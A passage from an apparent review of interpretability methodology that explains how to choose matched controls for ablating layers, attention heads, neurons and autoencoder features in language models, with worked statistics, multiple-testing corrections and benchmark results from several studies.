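The random-direction control and the better-matched layer control gave opposite results in the same study, but both results can be correct. The concept's direction matters far more than an arbitrary direction at the same layer, while the handoff layer matters no more than other layers at a similar depth. Passing the direction control is therefore not evidence that the experimenter has found the right layer.

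### When a random ablation changes the text

If a random control has no effect on the behaviour, the code may not have applied the intervention. To address this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports how many of the generated texts changed as well as how often the behaviour occurred.

The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 100 requests that conflict mildly with values that models usually learn, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. For 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali defined the direction as the difference between the model's mean states on these requests and on the others, at layer 40 of 80, just before the model began to write. To avoid testing the direction on the requests it came from, Jalal-Kamali fitted it on half of them and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The ablation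 removed the direction at all 80 layers so that later layers could not add it back. A panel of six language models classified the responses.

| | Test half 1 | Test half 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, no ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Texts changed by the random ablation | 42 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

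Ablating the random direction changed most of the texts but hardly affected the number of clarifying questions. Ablating the fitted direction changed every text and eliminated more than half of the questions. With the random direction as the control, the specific effect is 12 − 2 = 10 questions in the first half and 18 − 0 = 18 in the second. The two fitted directions came from separate prompts but had a cosine of 0.82, so they are largely the same direction.

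The changed texts say little about the size of the disturbance, however. The model always chose its most likely next token, so a small change could switch one close decision, and everything after it would then differ. The disturbance probably was small. The paper describes the random direction as having equal norm, but that refers to the direction vector, which is scaled to length 1 in both cases. An ablation removes the state's component along the vector, and that component can be much smaller for a random direction. The typical state at layer 40 has a length of 12.1 in 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction would typically remove

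$$\frac{12.1}{\sqrt{8192}} \approx 0.13$$

or about 1% of the state's length. The fitted direction was chosen because the states differ along it, so it may well remove more. Jalal-Kamali also used only one random direction for each half. The control rules out the idea that removing just any direction stops the clarifying questions. It does not rule out that a larger change in an irrelevant direction would have the same effect.

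To test that, the researcher can match the amount removed as well as the number of directions. For a target direction *u* and a random direction *r*, both of length 1, the matched change is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\, r$$

This changes the state by the same length as removing *u* would, but along *r*. It adds something new along *r*, so it is no longer an ablation and tends to make the control more disruptive. Running both versions of the control would show how much the result depends on the size of the change.

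### Controls of equal length, and the wrong task

The length of the change is easier to match when the intervention adds a vector, because the change is then as long as the vector. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) matched lengths this way for simple sequence tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used three sets of 16 symbols, including the integers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p, and operations such as finding the next or previous symbol.

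Shan tested whether the difference between two operations carries over from numbers to letters. The test took the model's state on a prompt for the number before 3 and subtracted its state on a prompt for the number after 3. If the difference carries over, adding it to the state for a prompt about the letter after "i" should move the model's answer from "j" towards "h". The score is the shift in log-probability from "j" to "h", as a share of the shift produced by changing the prompt itself.

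For every added vector, Shan also tried 32 random vectors of the same length and subtracted their average effect, which applies the specific-effect formula to directions. Another control was the difference vector for a wrong pair of operations, scaled to the same length. This control is more demanding because the vector comes from the model's own states on a similar task. A random vector mostly points in directions along which the model's states may hardly vary, so it might have little effect for that reason alone. To check the code, Shan also ran four versions of the intervention that should change nothing.

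Of 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol sets and operations, only the change from next to previous between numbers and letters met all the criteria in both the data used to choose the layers and the data held back for confirmation. A second run with different intervention software gave the same numbers, which makes a coding error less likely, but both runs tested the same model. This result suggests that most of a broad claim can fail under demanding controls, though many of the 36 combinations failed earlier because the model could not do the tasks reliably enough to test.

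### When the target layers have no effect

Controls also matter when the target shows no effect, because the measurement may be unable to detect one. The earlier study of cell models mentioned in the section on features, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), tested whether particular parts of Geneformer help to predict which genes respond when an experiment suppresses another gene. The predictions came from the model's attention between pairs of genes, and their average AUC over 280 suppressed genes was 0.704.

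| Ablation | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| All 18 heads of layer 14 | 0.704 |
| MLP of layer 15 | 0.704 |
| MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| 20 heads chosen at random | 0.697 |

Ablating the layers that looked most promising had no effect, but ablating a random set of heads had a small, statistically significant effect. Three other random sets lowered the AUC by between 0.0004 and 0.0028, and only the largest drop was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the predictive signal is spread across the network. Because ablating random heads did change the AUC, the null results are harder to attribute to a measure that doesn't respond to ablation.

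Another possible explanation is that the score was computed from attention that the ablated components could not affect. The baseline of 0.704 is also the AUC that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablated runs also used attention from that layer, removing heads in layer 14 or MLPs in layers 13 to 15 could not have changed the score, because these components act after layer 13 has computed its attention. This would explain why the target layers matched the baseline to three decimal places. Most randomly chosen heads would come from earlier layers and could change the score.

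Kendiukhov checked that the interventions altered the model's internal states and final outputs, but that check would succeed whether the null results reflect the model or the order of its layers, since both can change downstream of the layer where the score was read. For this kind of measure, a control has to match the distance to the layer that supplies the score. Ablating one whole layer well before layer 13, and scoring the late ablations from the model's final output, would distinguish the two explanations.

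## Matched control sets for heads, neurons and features

A 28-layer model has few layers to compare with a target layer, but even GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. A researcher who has shortlisted five heads can compare them with hundreds of other sets of five and count how many do as much damage.

### The procedure

1. Split the prompts at random into a discovery half and a held-out half, before measuring any effect.
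2. Measure every component on the discovery half and take the highest-scoring ones as candidates.
3. Draw many control sets that share the candidates' relevant properties.
4. Measure the candidates and the control sets on the held-out half, with the same intervention and score.
5. Report the candidates' effect, the spread of the control effects, and how many control sets equalled or beat the candidates.

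Researchers need the held-out half because each measured effect is a true effect plus an error that depends on the prompts. Picking the largest of 144 measurements tends to select heads whose errors were large and positive. If no head had any true effect and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the top five would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, but their expected average on new prompts would be zero. Researchers can also avoid this bias by choosing candidates without using ablation scores, as Xu did.

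If *k* of *B* control sets equal or beat the candidates, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the candidate set itself, so the smallest possible value is 1/(*B* + 1), as with control layers.

### What each kind of matching rules out

| Property matched | Explanation it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing any five heads would do this | Some layers are more fragile than others |
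| Layer | Removing any five heads from these layers would do this | The candidates may be more active than their neighbours |
| Activity | Removing any equally active heads would do this | Output weights, which scale what a head writes |
| Size of the removed vector | Any change of this length would do this | The direction of the change |

Layer matching also takes care of depth, which the previous section discussed. Matching the size of the removed vector takes a calculation. Zero ablation of a head removes $W_O^{h} r_h$, and

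$$\|W_O^{h} r_h\| \le \|W_O^{h}\|\,\|r_h\|$$

so two heads with equally long results can still write vectors of very different lengths. For a neuron, the removed vector has length $|s_k - c|\,\|v_k\|$. For a set of features with directions of length 1, the angles between them also matter:

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_j f_j\Big\|^2 = \sum_j a_j^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i a_j\, (f_i \cdot f_j)$$

Removing two features of strengths 3 and 4 subtracts a vector of length 5 if their directions are perpendicular, and almost 7 if their directions are nearly the same. A control set with the same total strength can therefore remove a vector of a different length.

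### A misplaced hook in GPT-2 small

Huang applied this procedure to the repeated-word task after finding an error in existing ablation code. The code zeroed 64 coordinates after the output matrix had mixed the heads, the mistake described in the section on attention heads.

Huang measured the effects of all 144 heads on the discovery half with the faulty code and with a corrected version. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads, though two unrelated rankings would also share none about 84% of the time. The two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. Huang calls this comparable to the 0.412 nats for the selected heads, although it is only a sixth as large. But it is more than twice the effect of an average head, which is enough to reorder most of the ranking.

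The faulty hook also changes the model's output, so a changed output doesn't show that a hook works correctly. Huang's tests therefore check that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the projection's input and leaves the rest of that input unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output.

### Accuracy at the floor and the ceiling

GPT-2 small gave the right word in 99.5% of the 200 copying sequences. As a comparison task, Huang used 200 addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20, written like "Q: 7+5=". The model got none of them right.

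With accuracy on the additions at its floor, any heads whose removal lowered copying accuracy would have seemed to matter only for copying, even if addition also depended on them. Log-probability averaged −7.44 nats on addition and could still fall on both tasks, so Huang used it for the selection and all the comparisons.

### The held-out comparison

With layers and heads numbered from 0, the five selected heads were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. The table gives average effects in nats, with the 5th to 95th percentile of the control sets in brackets. Huang also repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers and 72 heads.

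| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random sets, copying | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched sets, copying | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random sets, copying minus addition | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

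A layer-matched set for GPT-2 small replaces the three selected heads in layer 0 with three of the other nine, and the selected heads in layers 1 and 11 with one of the other 11 in each. The number of possible sets is

$$\binom{9}{3} \times 11 \times 11 = 84 \times 121 = 10{,}164$$

None of the 1,000 that Huang drew reached 0.412 nats, so

$$p = \frac{0+1}{1000+1} = \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.001$$

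This is the smallest *p*-value that 1,000 draws can give. Huang could have checked all 10,164 sets without running the model again, because a set's effect in this study is the average of five single-head effects already measured. For the same reason, the study does not show the effect of removing all five heads at once.

Huang drew each layer's replacements without repeats, so one head could not stand in for all three candidates in layer 0, and left out the selected heads, so no candidate could serve as its own control. The random sets could include any of the 144 heads, so about 16% of them should contain at least one selected head. This makes the comparison slightly stricter, because the selected heads account for about half of the summed effect of all 144, and the other 139 average only about 0.015 nats each.

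The low *p*-value rules out a lucky selection, but not the possibility that heads differ only in how much general disruption their removal causes. The selected heads were the top five on the discovery half, and the rank correlation between the two halves was 0.974. Because the ranking was so stable, hardly any other set of five could beat them on the held-out half, even if general disruption were the only difference between heads. The size of the gap is more informative. Removing a selected head does 0.361 nats more damage, on average, than removing another head from the same layers.

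### A control task and the difference of differences

To find out whether the damage is confined to copying, the researcher measures the same ablation on a control task and subtracts. For a set of heads *S*,

$$D(S) = E_{\text{target}}(S) - E_{\text{control}}(S)$$

Each *E* is a difference between an intact and an ablated run, so *D* is a difference of differences. If the ablation damages both tasks equally, *D* is zero.

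For the selected heads in GPT-2 small, *D* was 0.139 nats. Removing one of them did 0.412 nats of damage on copying and 0.273 on addition, so about two-thirds of the damage also appeared on a task unrelated to the selection. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a *D* at least as large, which gives *p* = 78/1001, or 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, removing the selected heads again damaged copying more than removing either kind of control set (*p* = 0.001), but *D* fell to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). There is good evidence that these heads affect copying more than other heads in GPT-2 small do, but little evidence that their role is specific to copying.

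The result was different in DistilGPT2. Ablating its selected heads worsened copying by 0.586 nats but addition by only 0.094, and no random set had as large a *D* (*p* = 0.001). The faulty hook failed there too, with a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared top-five heads. Copying accuracy was 90.0%, so the ceiling was less of a problem.

Subtracting one task's effect from the other assumes that general damage has the same effect, in nats, on both. Suppose its effect is twice as large on copying as on addition. Heads that do only general damage, with an effect of 0.4 nats on copying, would then have an effect of 0.2 on addition and a *D* of 0.2. Random sets would not expose the problem, because their effects are so small that their *D* stays near zero.

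The ratio of damage on copying to damage on addition supports Huang's conclusions for both models. In GPT-2 small, random sets do an average of 0.029 nats of damage on copying and 0.018 on addition, a ratio of 1.6. The selected heads do far more damage, but in about the same proportion, with a ratio of 1.5. In DistilGPT2, the ratio is about 6 for the selected heads and 1.4 for random sets.

The control task is also questionable. A log-probability of −7.44 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.0006, so the model was not really doing arithmetic, and the score may largely reflect how readily it writes any number. A better control task would roughly match the target task in answer length and in how well the model performs it. Huang tried only one control task and one data split, in two closely related models, and did not repeat the zero ablations with mean or resampled values.

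### A set too large to match

Ablating a whole set at once requires a new run for every control set, so researchers usually draw fewer. Wang (2026) used five per comparison in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 1/6.

Wang used the model's weights to find candidates. For each pair of heads, Wang calculated how closely the directions one writes align with the directions the other reads, then clustered the heads into groups. One group of 30 in GPT-2 small contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their attention patterns. The grouping did not use ablation scores, so it did not need a held-out half.

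Each test prompt was 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The score is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy, which was 12.40 nats in the intact model. The first block acts as a control task, so damage that raises both losses equally cancels out. Replacing the 30 heads' outputs with their means reduced the score by 94.7%. Doing the same to five control sets, each matched to the 30 heads by number of heads per layer, reduced it by a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

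One of Wang's smaller comparisons shows why the individual control results matter. The loss of gain was 13.5% for 24 heads of the group, excluding the five induction heads and one head that attends to the previous token. The median loss for the five control sets was 5.6%, but for one of them the loss was 36.1%.

A layer-matched control set can avoid the candidates only if they make up no more than half of every layer. Some groups in other models broke this rule. In this table, the layer-matched sets borrow heads from the group itself where a layer has too few others, and the size-matched sets come entirely from outside the group but ignore layers. (The GPT-2 small controls are new draws.)

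| Model | Heads in group | Gain destroyed: group | Layer-matched | Size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

In Pythia-2.8B, the group took up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so any layer-matched control set had to overlap with it. Each layer-matched set of 443 heads included 222 from the group, and removing those alone could have caused the 90.5% loss. The five size-matched sets don't overlap with the group, but they still differ from it in depth. They were all drawn from the 581 heads outside the group, so any two share at least 305 heads and the five are hardly independent. Still, the model lost almost none of its copying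 ability when Wang removed three-quarters of the heads outside the group, which is good evidence that it can copy without most of them.

To match layers as well, a researcher could ablate random subsets of the group, each small enough that every layer has at least as many heads outside the group as the subset takes from that layer. The group's remaining heads might compensate for the ablated ones and hide the effect, so a positive result would be more informative than a null one.

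The 101.3% loss in the GPT-Neo row is uninformative, because removing almost any 32 heads from the same layers has the same effect. Without the controls, it would look like one of the strongest results in the table. Wang reports this model as a caveat.

Wang also ranked neurons by how strongly their output directions align with what the induction heads read. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the gain, while ablating control sets with the same number of neurons in each layer removed a median of 0.1% and at most 0.9%. Ablating the top 100 removed only 0.6%, so the contribution is spread over many neurons. In Pythia-160M, ablating the top 1,000 removed 37.1% of the gain, compared with 5.1% for the control sets, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, compared with 0.09 for the control sets. Those neurons evidently matter for much more than copying. Controls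 matched for activity, or for the length of the vector that ablation removes, would help show how much of the difference comes from the top neurons' general importance.

### Matching features by the size of the removed vector

The features in an ablated set are often unusually strong, so removing an equal number of random features may subtract a much shorter vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, controlled for this when studying chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Five models with up to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, once directly and once after written reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at the answer position in each run. They then subtracted the features active in both runs from the state in the direct run and measured how far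 the probability of the answer fell.

| Features subtracted from the direct run | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Shared by both runs | Large |
| Same number, active in only one of the runs | Close to zero |
| Same number, active only in the direct run | Close to zero |
| Active only in the direct run, removed vector of equal length | Close to zero |
| Same number, the strongest in the direct run | Slightly above the shared features |

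The equal-length control is the most informative of the three random ones because it rules out that any change of that size would have lowered the probability. It works only if the leftover features are strong or numerous enough to add up to the same length. The control in the second row is weaker than it looks, because a feature active only in the reasoning run has zero strength in the direct run, so subtracting it there changes nothing.

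In the last row, choosing features by strength alone worked slightly better than choosing those shared with the reasoning run. Wang, Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the shared features are nearly as potent as the strongest ones, even though they weren't chosen for strength. But if most of the strongest features are also shared, the two sets are nearly the same, and we can't tell from the comparison whether sharing itself matters. Knowing how much the two sets overlap would help to settle this.

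Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, matched features on a different property, their estimated influence on the output. They studied Gemma-2-2B using a set of features that reproduce what its MLPs compute. Their software grouped features by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin". To test the groups, they used prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. They suppressed the features for that state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model now named the other state's capital.

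This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Random features from outside the labelled groups, with as many in each layer as the labelled set, succeeded for 0.7%. The most influential features, taken in order until their total influence matched that of the labelled set, succeeded for 4.2%. The gap varied by subject. For painters' first names, the labelled features succeeded for 18.9% of pairs and the influence-matched ones for 7.1%.

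The second control is harder to beat, because features unrelated to Austin are unlikely to produce the word "Austin" however many are amplified. Birardi and Paulo also gave the labelled features more attempts, counting the best of seven combinations of concepts for each pair against the best of three random sets. This difference cannot plausibly explain a gap of 72 percentage points, but giving every method the same number of attempts would have made the comparison cleaner.

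### A Gemma head whose advantage shrank

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares one head with several differently matched controls. Bektursun froze layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, and trained small networks around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. Head 28 in that layer attends strongly to repeated words in English text. Zeroing it lowered the robot's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0% over 30 trials. Zeroing head 5, which scores low for attention to repeated words, lowered it only to 46.7%.

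Bektursun then compared head 28 with the three heads closest to it on each of several properties.

| Control heads | Average drop in success (points) | Head 28's drop as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 5, low score for repeated words | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| 5, 8 and 19, closest in activation norm | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| 18, 22 and 25, closest in output-projection norm | 45.6 | 1.2 |

Activation norm is the length of the head's output on the robot task, and output-projection norm is the size of the head's block of the output matrix. Matching on how much the activation varies selected heads 5, 8 and 19 again, so it was not a separate check.

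The drops behind the 45.6-point average varied widely. Bektursun also ablated each of the layer's 32 heads, and heads 18 and 25 caused drops of 60.0 and 56.7 points, both larger than head 28's 53.3. The third control, head 22, must therefore have caused a drop of only about 20 points. Bektursun concludes that output-projection norm partly predicts the effect. But in a regression over all 32 heads, that norm was not a significant predictor (*p* = 0.75), and four properties together explained only 15% of the variance. Three control heads are too few to show that large output weights account for head 28's effect.

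Head 28 is not exceptional. It ranked fourth of 32 heads, and the average head in the layer caused a drop of 25.9 points, about half of head 28's. The original ratio of head 28's drop to head 5's, 3.2, was also the highest from five training runs, which averaged 1.82.

### Controls that are too easy or too close

Choosing controls for their lack of effect can make almost any candidate look special. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. They ranked heads by patching on one set of prompts and ablated them cumulatively on another, so the selection was sound. But the control for each head was the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero when they ablated the top-ranked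 heads, but only after almost all the heads were ablated in the control condition. This shows that the ranking separates the heads that matter from those that do not, but testing whether the top heads matter more than typical heads in their layers would require controls chosen at random within each layer.

The opposite mistake is over-matching, in which the controls share the property that makes the target matter. In the extreme case, a researcher picks controls with the same ablation effect as the target, so the specific effect is zero by construction. A less obvious case is comparing an induction head only with other induction heads in its layer, which would make induction heads seem unimportant.

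Output size is the hardest property to decide whether to match on. Suppose a head's effect is always twice the length of the vector it writes, and a head involved in the task writes a vector of length 0.3 while a typical head writes one of length 0.1. The task head's specific effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 when the controls are typical heads, but zero when the controls also write vectors of length 0.3. Matching on size is correct if the head writes large vectors on every text, because its effect is then generic disruption. But if the head writes a large vector in response to the task, size is part of how it performs the task, and matching removes a real effect.

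Measuring size on other texts helps distinguish these cases. A control head that writes as strongly as the target on ordinary text matches the target's general strength, but still allows the target to be more active on the task. The same applies to features, since a feature for French text should be more active on French prompts than its controls are. For the Gemma head, two explanations remain. Removing head 18 or 25 may do as much harm as removing head 28 because removing any head with large output weights is disruptive, or because all three heads do the same job for the robot. Ablating them in pairs and measuring a second task under the same ablations would help distinguish these explanations.

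## Choosing the granularity and wording the claim

A causal claim depends on its controls and on its granularity, the size of the unit it names. A researcher who has traced a behaviour to one layer can stop there or go on to test heads, neurons or features. Going further isn't always better, because each kind of unit can mislead in its own way.

| Unit | Candidates in GPT-2 small | What a positive result supports | What it depends on | Usual failure |
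|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | Later layers needed this state or this update | Which of the two the researcher removed, and at which tokens | Generic disruption |
| Attention head | 144 | Something this head wrote mattered | The replacement value, and which other heads still work | Backup heads hide the effect, or the head serves many tasks |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | This neuron's activation mattered | The method of ranking neurons, and the prompts | Tiny effects, and several unrelated functions in one neuron |
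| Feature | 12,288 to 98,304 per autoencoder | This learned direction mattered at its current strength | The autoencoder's size and training run | Another autoencoder yields different features |

Finer units are often easier to describe. A feature that is active on French text can be described in one line, while a layer contributes to almost everything the model does. But finer units tend to have smaller effects. In Wang's copying test, for example, 30 heads mattered far more than 100 neurons.

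*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against neighbouring levels. If one neuron seems to carry information, they can check whether the rest of the layer still carries it without that neuron. If a pattern across many neurons seems to matter, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

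### The cost of testing many units

If no unit in GPT-2 small affects a behaviour and a researcher tests every unit at a 5% threshold, on average 5% of them will pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The last column gives the effect, in standard errors, that a unit needs to pass the corrected threshold in a one-sided test with normally distributed errors. Without the correction, the effect must be at least 1.6 standard errors.

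| Unit | Tests | Expected false positives at 5% | Corrected threshold | Effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | 0.6 | 0.0042 | 2.6 |
| Head | 144 | 7 | 0.00035 | 3.4 |
| Feature (one small autoencoder) | 12,288 | 614 | 0.0000041 | 4.5 |
| Neuron | 36,864 | 1,843 | 0.0000014 | 4.7 |

If 2,000 neurons passed the uncorrected test, chance alone could therefore account for about nine in ten of them. The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the tests are independent. But all the neurons are tested on the same prompts, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the actual number can be far from the expected one.

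Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a neuron's effect at a threshold of 4.7 standard errors takes about eight times as many prompts as it would in a single test, where the threshold is 1.6. The neuron's smaller effect raises the number further.

The Bonferroni correction also rules out testing the best of *N* neurons by comparing it with all the others, because the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/*N*, which is always above the corrected threshold of 0.05/*N*. The *p*-value for a single neuron has to come from the variation between prompts instead.

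A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\, q$$

and accepts the first *k* units. With *q* = 0.1, about a tenth of the accepted units should be false positives at most, on average, if the tests are independent. This suits a shortlist that the researcher will test again.

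Splitting the prompts is often simpler. A researcher who picks 20 neurons on one half and tests each on the other half has to correct for only 20 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Testing all 20 together as one set needs no correction, and Huang's copying study tested its five heads this way. Any other choice the researcher makes after seeing the results also adds tests. Trying 144 heads with two replacement values and three scores makes 864 tests, with about 43 false positives expected at a threshold of 0.05.

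### Which methods and units do best on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare localisation methods on the same tasks and models. In its first part, each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share *k* of the connections, patches the rest with values from another prompt, and measures the faithfulness *f* of the circuit that remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes and calculates

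$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 \left|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\right| dk$$

A distance of zero means that circuits of every size match the full model. These are the distances for the "Mary and John" task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
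| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Averaged gradients, whole components | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The fourth method, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts' embeddings, did best overall. Exact patching did much worse in Qwen, which is surprising because attribution patching is only an estimate of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran exact patching, which is slow, on too few examples. Exact patching also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

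The last row is weak evidence against using heads as the unit of analysis, because the benchmark counts a whole component as all of its outgoing connections. A circuit made of heads and MLPs therefore can't be as small as one made of selected connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition that received eight further methods for this part. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the training prompts. Different methods did best on different measures, so there was no overall winner.

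The second part of the benchmark, which is more directly relevant to features, tests how well a researcher can locate the part of a state that holds a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The researcher takes that part from a run on "30 + 47", which has no carry, and inserts it into a run on "17 + 25". If the part holds the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such predictions that are correct. This table gives Arad and colleagues' updated results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

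| What the researcher patches | Continent of a city | Position of the right option | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 53 (62) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Selected coordinates of the state | 68 (80) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Fitted subspace | 75 (83) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Fitted, with a nonlinear network | 83 (89) | 81 (94) | Not tested |

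Mueller and colleagues concluded that features were no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector. Here they patched coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is not about MLP neurons. It is still a poor result for features, because an autoencoder is supposed to find more meaningful directions than the model's existing coordinates.

Distributed alignment search uses the labelled examples to shape the directions of the fitted subspaces. With features and coordinates, the labels only help to choose among directions that already exist. The fitted subspaces therefore have an advantage, but they can also work through a dormant pathway, a risk that grows with more flexible methods. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method can find variables that the model does not contain, and they want further checks before treating the last row as progress.

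*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares features with MLP neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching the attribution method to RelP, which treats attention weights, gates and normalisation scales as constants when calculating gradients, closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron at two token positions as two, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour.

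These sentences follow a few templates, so 200 neurons may not be enough for agreement in ordinary text. But the comparison shows that much of the apparent advantage of features came from a poor choice of neurons and a weaker attribution method. The paper also reports that RelP had the best scores on the first part of the benchmark.

### When to stop and when to go on

Heads and whole MLPs recur across prompts, but they also recur across tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both kinds of recurrence in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers defined each prompt's circuit as the top-scoring 10% of units, and each task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 prompt circuits.

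With heads and MLP blocks as the units, the task's circuit covered a median of 78% to 89% of each prompt's circuit, depending on the attribution method. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With MLP neurons, coverage fell to about 4%, but ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task far more than ablating any other task's circuit did. The paper concludes that whole components are too coarse to isolate a task and single neurons are too fine to characterise it. Preliminary results suggest that features solve neither problem.

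The evidence against heads is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Under one attribution method, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits for the two Gemma models, and an MLP block is half a layer. The low specificity may therefore come mostly from the MLPs, although the few heads that several tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B had general roles. The 4% figure is based on a tenth of all neurons, which is at least 22,900 per prompt, and many of those probably hardly matter. Ablating only the recurring neurons still did serious damage.

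Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits with an overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while one method applied to two tasks produced an overlap of 0.56. A claim about a circuit should therefore name the method used to find it.

Neurons are a better unit if the claim is about a broad kind of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on another task.

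| Neurons chosen for | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | On tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each row compares the same neurons under the same intervention, so differences in the number of neurons cannot explain the gap. But tasks of one kind also share words and formats, which might contribute to it. Han and colleagues found that similar wording did not fully explain why related tasks shared neurons, but that check did not cover the loss of accuracy.

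Stopping at heads makes sense if their effect is already specific and recurs on new prompts, and the claim needs no more detail. A head is a real part of the model, and testing 144 of them is manageable. Stopping at a subspace can also be reasonable, because subspaces may be more stable than the features inside them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features vary between separately trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupy recur.

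To see how this can happen, suppose that one autoencoder finds two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and another finds

$$g_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

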